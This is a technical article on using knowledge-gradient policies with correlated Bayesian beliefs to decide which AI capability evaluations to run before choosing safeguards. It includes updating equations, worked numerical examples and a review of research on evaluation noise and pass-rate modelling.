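# Knowledge-Gradient Policies with Correlated Beliefs for Choosing AI Evaluations

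## Background: choosing the next evaluation under uncertainty

A knowledge-gradient policy is a rule for choosing the next measurement when measurements are costly and a decision depends on the results. For each available measurement, the decision-maker calculates how much the result would improve the eventual decision on average, then makes the measurement with the largest expected gain. Operations researchers developed the rule, and others have since applied it to drug discovery, materials science and computer simulation. *The Knowledge Gradient*, Warren Powell's overview of research from his laboratory at Princeton University, recommends it for problems where experiments are expensive and the experimenter must make the most of prior knowledge.

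Evaluating advanced AI systems is a problem of this kind. Before a developer releases a model, somebody has to decide which safeguards it needs, and an evaluator who has finished the routine benchmarks may have time and money for only a few more tests. Candidate tests vary enormously in cost. Those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 range from automated question sets on virology to an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to work on a problem alongside specialists in language models. Anthropic also had to make several separate judgements, including whether the model could help people make biological weapons and whether it could automate AI research. An evaluator in that position needs a way to choose which test to run next.

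### Beliefs, tests and thresholds

An evaluation question is an uncertain quantity about an AI system that matters for a decision, such as how capable the system is at cyberattacks. The evaluator's belief about this quantity is a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is fully described by its mean, μ, and variance, σ². The mean is the evaluator's current best estimate, and the variance measures how unsure they are. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the estimate. The true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying within one standard deviation of the mean.

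A test is one run of an evaluation. It returns a score equal to the true value plus a random error, the measurement noise, whose variance is λ. The error has several sources: the particular tasks in the test, chance variation in the model's answers, inconsistent grading. When a score y comes in, Bayes' rule turns the belief held before the test (the prior) into a new one (the posterior), which is again normal:

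posterior mean = μ + [σ² / (σ² + λ)] × (y − μ)

posterior variance = σ²λ / (σ² + λ)

The fraction in square brackets is the weight given to the new score. It is near 1 when the test is precise and the evaluator knew little beforehand, and near 0 when the test is noisy or the evaluator was already fairly sure.

The decision threshold, the estimate at which the preferred action changes, connects beliefs to action. Suppose an evaluator rates a model's skill at political persuasion from 0 to 100, and the net benefit of extra safeguards equals the true value minus 50. The safeguards are then worth adding only if the true value exceeds 50, so an evaluator with an estimate of 46 would leave them out. Real thresholds are seldom this simple, though some include a number. For example, one sign Anthropic looks for in judging the risk from automated research is a sustained doubling, attributable to AI,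 in the pace of its own AI progress.

### When a test is worth nothing

The value of information from a test is the expected value of the best decision after seeing the result, minus the value of the best decision available without it. In symbols, with V(a) for the value of action a, it is

E[ max over a of E(V(a) | result) ] − max over a of E(V(a))

where the outer average runs over all the results that the test might return.

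Suppose that one action, a*, remains the best whatever the result. The first term is then the average over results of E(V(a*) | result). Posterior expectations average to the prior expectation, so this equals E(V(a*)), which is also the second term, and the difference is zero. For example, suppose the estimate is 30, the threshold for adding safeguards is 50, and a test would raise the estimate to 38 on a pass or lower it to 26 on a fail. The estimate stays below the threshold either way, so the evaluator adds no safeguards. The test may be well designed and scientifically interesting, but it has no value for this decision and does not justify spending any resources on it for that purpose.

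Developers already reason this way without the algebra. For models that do not push the frontier, Anthropic may skip costly work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people at a dangerous task, because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. Similarly, a score near a threshold is a reason to repeat a test only if someone would act differently on a result from the other side. The system card that describes Anthropic's practice also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on a long virology task, where anything above 0.80 counts as notable. A repeat could easily have fallen below that threshold. But Anthropic was already treating the model, like earlier ones, as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, and had protections in place for that case. A score of 0.79 would be very unlikely to have led the company to remove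 them.

### The knowledge gradient for independent beliefs

Under a normally distributed belief, no score is impossible, so even an unpromising test has a tiny chance of changing the decision. The knowledge gradient measures how much a test is worth as the expected gain in the value of the best decision from running that one test and then deciding at once. In this one-step lookahead, the evaluator judges each test as if it were the last before the decision, runs the one with the highest knowledge gradient, updates the belief and repeats.

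The calculation is short when beliefs are independent, meaning that a test of one question leaves the beliefs about all the others where they were. Before testing question x, the evaluator does not know where the posterior mean will land, but does know its distribution. It is normal, it centres on the present mean, and its standard deviation is the update size:

s_x = σ_x² / √(λ + σ_x²)

This is the weight on the new score multiplied by the standard deviation of the score itself. With a noiseless test s_x equals the full prior standard deviation, since the test would settle the question. As the noise grows, s_x shrinks towards zero. The knowledge gradient is then

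value of testing x = s_x f(−gap_x / s_x), where f(z) = φ(z) + zΦ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The gap is the distance from the current estimate to the best competing option. In a decision about safeguards, the competing option is the other action, so the gap is the distance to the decision threshold.

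To derive the formula from the definition, suppose first that the estimate lies below the threshold by an amount gap. Without the test, the evaluator would add no safeguards, which is worth 0. After the test, the estimated value of adding safeguards will be −gap + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and the evaluator will add them only if this value is positive. The expected gain is therefore the average of max(−gap + sZ, 0), and integrating over the distribution of Z gives s f(−gap/s). If the estimate lies above the threshold, the gain comes from avoiding safeguards that turn out to be wasteful, and by symmetry the expression is the same.

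In the persuasion case, let the prior variance be 64 and the noise variance 36. The update size is 64 / √100 = 6.4, and the gap is 50 − 46 = 4, so z = −4/6.4 = −0.625. At this z, φ is 0.328 and Φ is 0.266, so f = 0.328 − 0.625 × 0.266 = 0.162. Multiplying by 6.4 gives a value of 1.04 units. Equivalently, there is a 27 percent chance of a score above 52.25, the level needed to pull the estimate past 50. When that happens, the safeguards look worth 3.9 units on average. If the test costs more than about one unit, the evaluator should decide without it.

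The value of a test depends on how far the estimate is from the threshold, as well as on how uncertain the estimate is. A second question about the same model, how well it can copy itself to other computers, has an estimate of 32, the same threshold and the same noise, but a larger prior variance of 108. A test here has an update size of 9, so it would move the estimate further than the persuasion test would. But the estimate is 18 points from the threshold, so the test is worth only 0.08 units, about a fourteenth of the value of the persuasion test. An evaluator who always tested whatever was most uncertain would wrongly choose this test. Distance also matters a great deal for the persuasion test, which would be worth 2.55 units if the estimate were exactly at the threshold and 0.013 if it were 16 points away.

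The formula also covers a choice among many options, such as which of several risks should get the only available safeguards team. The gap for each option is the difference between its estimate and the highest estimate among the other options. This one comparison is enough because, under independence, testing an option changes only that option's estimate.

A known weakness of one-step lookahead is that it can reject a noisy test that would be valuable if repeated. Suppose the persuasion estimate were 42 and the only available test were a single short conversation, with a noise variance of 960. One conversation has an update size of 2 and a value of 0.000014 units, so an evaluator who counts one run at a time would drop it. But the average of fifteen conversations has a noise variance of 64, and together they have a value of 0.20 units, roughly 14,000 times that of one. Powell attributes this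 effect, in which value rises faster than the number of repetitions, to very noisy experiments, and says he discovered it with Peter Frazier and published it in 2010. The remedy is to treat a batch of repeated runs as a single candidate test.

### Origins of the method

The idea of valuing a measurement by how much it improves a decision predates the term "knowledge gradient". Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed it systematically in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), working out the value of sample information for normally distributed beliefs and simple choices between actions. In 1972 Jonas Mockus applied one-step Bayesian reasoning to finding the maximum of an unknown function, an early step in what researchers now call Bayesian optimisation.

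Ranking and selection, a separate line of work, studies how to pick the best of several uncertain alternatives. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) traces the problem to the 1950s, when statisticians wanted to identify the best grain variety or drug treatment, not just show that the options differed. Some procedures aim for a high probability of picking the best alternative. Others allocate a fixed number of samples to reduce the expected opportunity cost, which is the expected difference in value between the best alternative and the one chosen. The knowledge gradient belongs to the second group. Sampling does not change the value of the best alternative, so reducing the expected opportunity cost is equivalent to raising the expected value of the final choice. This aim also suits an evaluator better, because overlooking a large risk may do much more harm than confusing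 two nearly equal ones.

Gupta and Miescke (1996), in *Bayesian look ahead one-stage sampling allocations for selection of the best population*, applied one-step lookahead to this selection problem for independent normal populations with a common known variance. Frazier, Powell and Savas Dayanik studied the rule in 2008 and named it the knowledge gradient. They proved that it is optimal when one measurement remains, almost by definition, and also in the limit as the number of measurements goes to infinity. Their 2008 paper still assumed independent beliefs, but in 2009 they extended the method to correlated beliefs, under which one measurement can change many estimates. According to Powell, this appears to have been the first policy to account for such correlations explicitly. The 2009 paper won a Test of Time award in 2025 from INFORMS, the operations research society.

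### Why independence is a poor assumption for AI capabilities

Assuming independence can be reasonable for unrelated drug compounds, but it fits AI models badly because many of a model's capabilities grow out of the same training. For example, Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes this skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and adds that the improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. An evaluator with independent beliefs who saw an unexpectedly high score on a repair test would wrongly leave the exploitation estimate unchanged, which would be dangerous if that estimate were just under a threshold.

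Benchmarks overlap in a similar way. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 papers in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and observed that different benchmarks often test similar abilities. Developers draw on such links informally. When Anthropic judged whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, it conceded that it could not be certain and cited the fact that the model was more capable in general than predecessors it had already treated as able to give such help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published some weeks earlier, uses similar reasoning to reassure readers. Its discussion of alignment risk starts from the fact that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low risk.

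Such links are limited, so it would also be wrong to treat all capabilities as a single quantity. Claude Mythos 5.1 outperformed Claude Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's general capability evaluations, but it scored 0.58 on a test of virology knowledge, compared with 0.59 for the older model, and the biology experts who had worked with both models rated the newer one no higher.

Treating beliefs as correlated rather than independent can change which test to run. Suppose there is a cheap test of general coding ability, but no safeguard depends on coding ability as such. Under independent beliefs, the test's knowledge gradient is exactly zero, because the result changes no estimate that a decision depends on. If coding ability is correlated with skill at cyberattacks and at automated research, the same test shifts the estimates of both skills and may be worth running first.

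## How one test result changes beliefs about related questions

To work out how much a coding test should change an estimate of cyberattack skill, an evaluator needs a joint belief about both skills. The simplest choice is a joint normal distribution. Each evaluation question j still has a mean, μ_j, but the uncertainty is now described by a covariance matrix, Σ. The diagonal entry Σ_jj is the variance of question j, which measures how uncertain the evaluator is about it. The off-diagonal entry Σ_jk is the covariance of questions j and k, which equals their correlation ρ multiplied by their two standard deviations. If beliefs are independent, every off-diagonal entry is zero. Otherwise, testing one question also changes beliefs about others, and this change is called the spillover.

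### The updating equations

Suppose test x returns a score y, equal to the true value θ_x plus noise with variance λ. Under a joint normal belief, the evaluator can split any other question into a part that follows question x and a remainder that is independent of it:

θ_j = μ_j + (Σ_jx / Σ_xx) × (θ_x − μ_x) + remainder

The ratio Σ_jx / Σ_xx is the slope of a regression line. It gives the expected movement in θ_j for each unit of movement in θ_x. The score carries no information about the remainder, so the test can affect question j only by way of question x. The formula for a single question already gives the movement in the estimate of x, which is Σ_xx / (λ + Σ_xx) times the surprise, y − μ_x. Multiplying this by the slope cancels one Σ_xx and leaves

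new μ_j = μ_j + Σ_jx (y − μ_x) / (λ + Σ_xx)

The covariances follow in the same way. The test lowers the variance of question x by Σ_xx² / (λ + Σ_xx), and this reduction carries over to any pair of questions, j and k, after multiplication by both their slopes:

new Σ_jk = Σ_jk − Σ_jx Σ_kx / (λ + Σ_xx)

To update the whole covariance matrix Σ, the evaluator multiplies column x by its own transpose, divides by λ + Σ_xx, and subtracts the result from Σ. The subtracted matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row.

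The score y appears in the equation for the means but not in the one for the covariances. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) note in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* that with normal noise, the new variance does not depend on the result. An evaluator can therefore calculate, before running a test, how much uncertainty it will leave.

*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020), a tutorial for laboratory scientists, gives a small example that is useful for checking code. Three options have estimates of 20, 16 and 22. The third has a variance of 15 and covariances of 3 with the first and 4 with the second, and the noise variance is 9. A result of 19 on the third option, 3 lower than expected, reduces its estimate by 1.875, the first option's by 0.375 and the second's by 0.5. According to the tutorial, this kind of updating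 has found good designs among hundreds of alternatives in as few as 10 or 20 experiments, though the number depends on the covariance matrix.

Before the test, the surprise is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation √(λ + Σ_xx). The estimate for question j will therefore move by s_j(x) × Z, where Z is a standard normal variable and

s_j(x) = Σ_jx / √(λ + Σ_xx)

This is the update size of test x for question j. When j is the tested question, it reduces to the update size for independent beliefs. The standard deviation of the change in the estimate for j is the absolute value of s_j(x), but the sign is useful because a negative value means that a high score on x lowers the estimate. The same Z applies to every question, so one score moves all the estimates in fixed proportions. The variance of question j falls by exactly s_j(x)².

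### An invented example with three risks

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator wants to know how much an AI model would benefit from extra safeguards against the risks of autonomous software work (question 1), cyberattack (question 2) and automated AI research (question 3). Each quantity is a net benefit, so each decision threshold is zero. The prior means are 1.5, 0.1 and −0.2. The prior variances and the noise variance of each test are all 1. The prior correlations are 0.8 between questions 1 and 2, 0.8 between 1 and 3, and 0.4 between 2 and 3. With these beliefs, the evaluator would add safeguards against the risks of software work and cyberattack but not AI research.

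Test 1 returns 0.5, which is 1 lower than expected. Since λ + Σ_xx is 2, each estimate falls by half its covariance with question 1.

| | Before test 1 | After test 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, software work | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean, cyberattack | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Mean, AI research | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Variance, software work | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance, cyberattack | 1 | 0.68 |
| Variance, AI research | 1 | 0.68 |
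| Covariance, software work and each other question | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Covariance, cyberattack and AI research | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The software estimate moved furthest but is still well above zero, so the decision about software safeguards doesn't change. But the evaluator would now leave out the cyberattack safeguards, despite having run no cyberattack tests. Under the new belief, there is still a 36 percent chance that those safeguards would be worth having, and the change in decision depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.8.

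The covariance between cyberattack and AI research falls steeply because much of it came from software ability, which the evaluator now knows more about. A second software test would make it slightly negative, at −0.03, and unlimited software tests would bring it to −0.24. It turns negative because the evaluator assumed a correlation of only 0.4 between the two questions, and the correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if software ability were the only thing connecting them. The prior therefore implies that among models with equal software risk, those that pose more cyberattack risk tend to pose less risk from AI research. An evaluator who finds that implausible should raise the 0.4.

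The update sizes for all three tests, calculated from the prior, are:

| | Software work | Cyberattack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (software work) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Test 2 (cyberattack) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Test 3 (AI research) | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

Test 1 moves the other two estimates almost as far as their own tests would, but its value also depends on how close those estimates are to zero.

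### The ceiling on spillover

Repeating a test n times and averaging the scores divides the noise variance by n. As n grows, λ disappears from the updating equation and the variance of question j falls towards

Σ_jj − Σ_jx² / Σ_xx = (1 − ρ²) Σ_jj

Repeated tests of question x cannot reduce the variance of the belief about a related question below the variance of the part that is unrelated to x. That part accounts for 36 percent of the original variance when the correlation between the two questions is 0.8, and 84 percent when it is 0.4.

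In the example, one direct cyberattack test would reduce the variance of the cyberattack question from 1 to 0.5. One software test would reduce it to 0.68, two to 0.57 and three to 0.52, so the evaluator would need four software tests to do better than one direct test. No number of AI research tests could match the direct test, because they cannot bring the variance below 0.84. Indirect testing can equal one direct test here only if the correlation is above 0.71. A cheap test of a related skill may still be worth running first, but each repetition adds less, and if the decision needs a precise estimate, the evaluator will have to test the skill itself.

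### Errors that several tests share

The correlations so far are between true values. For example, a model that poses more risk in software work probably poses more in cyberattack. Measurement errors can also be correlated. Suppose the evaluator runs every test with the same agent software, and a fault in it makes the model give up too early. All the scores will then be too low. Both kinds of correlation look alike in the scores. Two low scores are evidence that other risks are low too if their shared cause is in the model, but if it is in the agent software, they are mainly evidence that the software needs fixing.

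Statisticians deal with this by adding the shared error to the list of unknowns. Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016), in *Multi-Information Source Optimization*, model each source of information as the true value plus a bias plus ordinary noise, and allow groups of sources to have correlated biases. Their examples include experiments in the same location and experiments by workers with comparable training. For an AI evaluator, one such group might be all the tests that use the same prompts and tools. A test then returns

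y = θ_x + b + e

where b is the shared error and e is fresh noise on each run. The updating equations keep their form, with the covariance between θ_j and the score on top of the fraction and the variance of the score underneath.

For example, suppose the noise variance of 1 is split into 0.5 for the shared error b and 0.5 for e. After test 1 alone, the estimates for the three risks are the same as before, because the total variance of the score is still 2. They change if the evaluator also runs test 2 with the same set-up. Suppose both scores are 1 lower than their prior means. If the errors were independent, the software and cyberattack estimates would each fall by 0.64 and the AI research estimate by 0.43. With the shared error, they fall by 0.55, 0.55 and 0.36, and the estimate of b falls by 0.30, because the set-up may have lowered both scores.

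Shared error also limits what repetition can achieve. Unlimited software tests with one set-up would leave a variance of 0.33 on the software question and 0.57 on the cyberattack question, compared with 0 and 0.36 if errors were independent. Varying the set-up can overcome this limit. *Bayesian Optimization Allowing for Common Random Numbers* (Pearce, Poloczek and Branke, 2019) studies the equivalent problem in computer simulation, where all runs with the same random seed use the same scenario. It splits the error for each seed into an offset common to all options, a bias that similar options share, and white noise. Each new seed draws a new error, so averaging over many seeds recovers the true value. Similarly, an evaluator can average out much of b by having several teams build their own prompts and tools, as long as the teams do not all make the same mistake.

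The prior mean of b doesn't have to be zero either. Poloczek and colleagues use zero by default because one seldom knows which way a source is biased, but they allow another value when there is a strong reason for it. Weak prompting usually makes a model look less capable than it is, which is a good reason for an evaluator to set the mean below zero.

A shared error can help when comparing options, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. In the example, the noise variance of the difference between two scores falls from 2 to 1. Xie, Frazier and Chick (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization via Simulation with Pairwise Sampling and Correlated Prior Beliefs*, combined correlated beliefs with correlated noise in a knowledge-gradient method and found that positively correlated noise helped it identify the best option. Shared error would help an evaluator who has to rank the risks,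 but not one who has to decide whether each risk is above a fixed threshold, because the error doesn't cancel when a score is compared with a fixed number.

The worst mistake is to treat the correlation between scores as the correlation between true values. With the split above, scores on the cyberattack and AI research tests have a covariance of 0.9, but only 0.4 of that comes from the model. An evaluator who used 0.9 in the prior would more than double the spillover between the two tests.

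### Pass rates and the normal model

Most AI evaluations return a count of passes and failures. If a model passes each of N independent tasks with probability p, the variance of its measured pass rate is p(1 − p)/N, which the evaluator can use as λ. At a true pass rate of 50 percent, 100 tasks give a standard error of 5 percentage points and 400 tasks give 2.5. With enough tasks, the measured pass rate is roughly normally distributed even though each result is a 0 or a 1, so the updating equations apply unchanged.

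The sample size that matters, N, is the number of different tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, the chance variation in a model's answers, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions the benchmark's makers chose. Asking every question ten times reduces only the prediction noise. The data noise is the same in every run of the benchmark, so it is another shared error. Tasks can also overlap, as when several questions concern the same passage of text, and then N overstates the amount of evidence.

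The normal approximation is inaccurate when there are few tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of different sizes with known true pass rates. With 100 tasks, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The approximation is worst for pass rates near 0 or 1. If a model fails all 20 tasks, the estimates of p and λ are both 0. An evaluator who put that λ into the updating equation would give the score a weight of 1 and conclude that the model certainly lacks the skill. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. After 20 failures, it still gives a 5 percent chance that the true rate is above 13 percent.

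Pass rates near 0 or 1 are easier to handle on the logit scale, which replaces p with the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). This scale has no upper or lower limit, which suits a normal distribution. Equal proportional changes in the odds are equal distances on the scale, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent is about as large as a rise from 50 to 67 percent. A pass-rate threshold of 20 percent becomes −1.39. But if the benefit of safeguards is proportional to the pass rate itself, the evaluator has to convert the possible values back to pass rates before averaging them.

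On this scale, the noise instead grows as the pass rate approaches 0 or 100 percent. In *The Knowledge Gradient with Logistic Belief Models for Binary Classification* (Wang, Wang and Powell, 2015), each pass or failure adds about p(1 − p) to the precision of the belief (one divided by its variance). N tasks therefore act like a single score with a noise variance of 1/(N p(1 − p)). For 100 tasks, this is 0.04 at a pass rate of 50 percent and about 1 at a pass rate of 1 percent, so a benchmark that is far too hard for a model gives little information about how far the model is from succeeding.

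Graded scores can be much more informative than pass/fail results, which carry at most one bit of information each. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. In trials with a planned 2,000 runs each, the tool cut the number of runs by an average of 73 percent for pass/fail scores and 95 percent for continuous scores. Evaluators should therefore prefer graded scores where graders can award partial credit reliably.

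### When a logistic model is necessary

When tasks are few, successes are rare or tasks differ widely in difficulty, modeling each result directly works better. A logistic belief model places the joint normal prior on underlying abilities, and the probability of passing a task is an S-shaped function of ability minus difficulty. The posterior is no longer exactly normal, so Wang and colleagues approximate it by finding the most probable abilities and fitting a normal distribution around them.

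Under such a model, the remaining uncertainty depends on the result, whereas the normal update lowers the variance by the same amount whatever the score. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decision Making for Expensive Cost Functions* (Wang, Wang and Powell, 2017) gives simple formulas for the probit version, which uses the cumulative normal curve Φ as its S-shape. Suppose a skill has an estimated ability of −2, or a pass rate of about 2 percent, with a variance of 1. A failure on one task lowers the estimate by 0.11 and the variance to 0.87. A pass raises the estimate by 1.32 and lowers the variance to 0.58. The pass moves the estimate about 12 times as far because it is much more surprising.

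A surprising result on one skill also changes the estimates for related skills. Letham and colleagues derived an exact formula for how one pass or failure changes the probability that a correlated quantity lies below a threshold. Suppose a second skill has the same estimate and variance as the first, a correlation of 0.8 with it, and a decision threshold of −1. The probability that the second skill is above the threshold starts at 16 percent. A single failure on the first skill lowers it to 13 percent, while a single pass raises it to about 52 percent. The large effect of a pass is a good reason not to abandon a test of a dangerous skill after a run of failures. To avoid stopping too early, Pilditch's tool multiplies its uncertainty by five before applying its stopping rule when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent.

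Evaluators already use models of this type. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. It analysed their successes and failures on five tasks with a model that linked the tasks and included a skill level for each participant, so five successes by one skilled person did not count as five independent pieces of evidence.

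Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, apply the approach to SWE-bench, a family of software engineering benchmarks. They fit the task parameters to the records of earlier AI agents, place a normal prior on the new agent's abilities, and update it after each pass or failure. One of their rules for choosing the next task uses the squared covariance between the task result and the full benchmark score, divided by the variance of the result. This is the square of the update size, with a binary result instead of a normally distributed one, and it equals the expected fall in the variance of the full score. After 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were wrong by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.5 for the plain pass rate on 50 random tasks. Their model also allows tasks with identical records among earlier agents to turn out differently for a new one.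 Removing this allowance raised the average error across the four benchmarks.

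## Choosing among linked options with the knowledge gradient

An evaluator who knows how far a test would move every estimate can work out what those movements are worth. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik did this in 2009 for choosing one option from many when the options' values are correlated. A developer faces this problem when it chooses one of several safeguard configurations for a new model. The configurations share parts such as filters and monitors, so a trial of one gives evidence about the others.

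### Each option as a line

Let a_i be the current estimate of the value of option i, and let b_i be the update size s_i(x) of test x for that option. After the test, the estimate will be a_i + b_i Z, where Z is the same standard normal variable for every option. The evaluator will then choose the option with the highest estimate, so the knowledge gradient of the test is

h(a, b) = E[ max_i (a_i + b_i Z) ] − max_i a_i

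Each option can be plotted against Z as a straight line with height a_i at Z = 0 and slope b_i. Once the result is known, the evaluator picks the option whose line is highest at that value of Z. The upper edge of the lines bends upwards wherever the highest line changes, and h is the average height of this edge minus its height at Z = 0.

To calculate the average, start with the option that is best now. Z averages zero, so the average height of this option's line is simply its current estimate, which cancels the second term of h. What remains is the extra height gained by switching to other options. Number the lines on the upper edge from the lowest slope to the highest, and let c_i be the value of Z at which line i crosses line i+1. To the right of Z = 0, each crossing makes the edge steeper by b_{i+1} − b_i, which adds (b_{i+1} − b_i) × max(Z − c_i, 0) to its height. The left side is a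 mirror image. The average of max(Z − c, 0) is f(−c), where f(z) = φ(z) + zΦ(z) as before, so

h(a, b) = Σ (b_{i+1} − b_i) f(−|c_i|), with c_i = (a_i − a_{i+1}) / (b_{i+1} − b_i)

The formula for independent beliefs is a special case. If a test changes only one estimate, every other slope is zero and the upper edge has a single bend, gap/s from zero. The sum then has one term, s f(−gap/s).

### Finding the lines that matter

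Some options would not be the best choice after any result. Their lines never reach the upper edge, and the evaluator has to drop them before adding up the terms. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik, in the *Online Supplement to "The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs"*, explain how to do this in one pass:

1. Sort the options by slope. If two have the same slope, keep only the one with the higher estimate.
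2. Take the lines in order, and find where each new line crosses the last line kept.
3. If this crossing lies at or to the left of the previous crossing, the last line kept is nowhere the highest. Drop it, and compare the new line with the one before it. Repeat until the crossings are in order.
4. Keep the new line and move on to the next.

Suppose a developer is choosing between light, standard and strict safeguards, and could run a trial of the strict configuration with a noise variance of 10. The variance of the belief about the strict configuration is 15, so each option's slope is its covariance with the strict configuration divided by √(10 + 15) = 5.

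| Configuration | Estimate (a) | Covariance with strict | Slope (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | −5 | −1 |
| Standard | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Strict | 9 | 15 | 3 |

The covariance between light and strict is negative because strict safeguards are worth most when misuse is common, which is when light ones do worst. The light and standard lines cross at Z = (10 − 11)/2 = −0.5, and the standard and strict lines at Z = (11 − 9)/2 = 1. These crossings are in increasing order, so all three lines stay in the calculation, and the trial is worth 2f(−0.5) + 2f(−1) = 0.396 + 0.167 = 0.56 units.

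The expected score is 9, and each unit of Z corresponds to 5 points. The developer would therefore keep the standard configuration after a score between 6.5 and 14, switch to strict after a higher score, and switch to light after a lower one. About 70 percent of the trial's value comes from scores below 6.5, which would lead the developer to adopt a configuration it had not tried. With independent beliefs, the developer would value the same trial at 0.45 units and never switch to light after it, whatever the score.

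A fourth configuration could have an estimate of 9.5 and a slope of 2. Its line crosses the standard line at 1.5, but the strict line crosses the fourth line earlier, at 0.5. The fourth configuration is therefore never the best choice, and the value of the trial stays at 0.56. A program that does not drop the fourth configuration would return 0.62, so this case is useful for checking code.

Sorting M options takes about M log M steps. The pass through the sorted list takes about M, because the algorithm can drop each line only once. Repeating this for M possible tests takes about M² log M steps, whereas independent beliefs require about M. For 80 options, this is roughly 40,000 steps instead of 80, which is trivial for a computer. When an evaluation takes hours or weeks, the extra calculation matters only if there are many thousands of options.

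### When all the options move together

The value of a test depends on the differences between slopes. A result that raised every estimate by the same amount would leave the choice unchanged, so correlation can lower a test's value as well as raise it.

This effect is strong in the example with three risks. The estimated benefits of safeguards are 1.5 for software work, 0.1 for cyberattack and −0.2 for AI research, and suppose the evaluator can assign its only safeguards team to just one of them. A software test has slopes of 0.71, 0.57 and 0.57. The cyberattack and AI research lines are parallel, so AI research, which is lower, can't become the best choice. The software and cyberattack lines are 1.4 apart in height but differ by only 0.14 in slope, so they cross at Z = −9.9, and there is practically no chance of a result that extreme. The software test would be worth 0.006 units if beliefs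 were independent, but with correlated beliefs none of the three tests is worth even a ten-millionth of a unit, so the evaluator should assign the team to software work without further testing. A high score would suggest that the model is riskier in general, which would matter a great deal if each risk had its own safeguards budget but doesn't help to rank the risks.

### Guarantees for few tests and for many

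With correlated beliefs, as with independent ones, the knowledge gradient is guaranteed to be optimal when one test is left and to find the best option as the number of tests goes to infinity.

Frazier and colleagues prove the result for the limit by contradiction. As results accumulate, the evaluator's beliefs converge to a limiting distribution. Suppose some test still had positive value under that distribution. The policy would keep choosing it over tests with no value, and so would run it infinitely often. But after infinitely many runs, the evaluator would know the test's answer exactly, and another run would have no value. So no test has any value in the limit. Finally, they show that the evaluator must then know which option is best, because any remaining uncertainty is about a shift common to all the options, which cannot change their order.

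With correlated beliefs, this can happen even if the policy stops testing some options, because an evaluator can learn an option's value by testing others that are perfectly correlated with it. But the theorem assumes that every option is available for testing. If a developer cannot try the strict configuration before release, for example, the ceiling on spillover applies, and unlimited trials of the other configurations may not reveal whether strict is best.

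For any number of tests in between, Frazier and colleagues bounded the expected loss from using the knowledge gradient instead of the best possible policy. A test's spread is the difference between its largest and smallest slopes. A test is worth most when all the options are tied, and its value is then its spread divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 times the spread. With N tests, the knowledge gradient gains at least as much on average as the best single test, so it can lose at most what the other N − 1 tests could add. The bound is therefore a sum of N − 1 terms, each about 0.4 times the largest spread available at that stage.

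This bound loosens as the number of tests grows. If the largest spread stayed at 2, the possible loss would be 0.8 units with two tests and 7.2 with ten. In the example with three configurations, a whole trial was worth only 0.56, so a bound of 7.2 would be almost useless to the developer.

### Why convergence says little about speed

Eventually finding the best option is a weak property, because testing every option equally often also achieves it. Frazier and colleagues point out that many policies with this property perform poorly. They treat convergence as a minimum requirement, which rules out a policy getting stuck on a few options forever. An evaluator with only ten tests also needs to know how quickly the policy learns.

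Yang, Gao and Ho (2023), in *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm*, show that the knowledge gradient does not learn at the fastest possible rate. They study independent options, for which the probability of choosing the wrong one eventually falls exponentially with the number of tests. The knowledge gradient falls short because it tests the best option too rarely relative to the others.

Their formulas imply that, in the long run, the knowledge gradient tests ten configurations equally often if all have equal noise and nine are worse than the best by the same amount. In the same case, the fastest rule spends a quarter of its tests on the best configuration and a twelfth on each of the others, because every comparison that matters involves the best one. It needs about 20 percent fewer tests than the knowledge gradient to reach the same very low probability of error.

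Yang and colleagues propose an "improved knowledge gradient", which also looks one step ahead but chooses the test that most increases the probability of picking the best option. They prove that it achieves the fastest rate, but it treats all wrong choices alike, whether the chosen option is slightly or disastrously worse than the best. This matters little when there are very many tests, because the expected loss and the probability of error then shrink at the same exponential rate. With only a few tests, an evaluator who cares about the size of mistakes has good reason to keep the original knowledge gradient.

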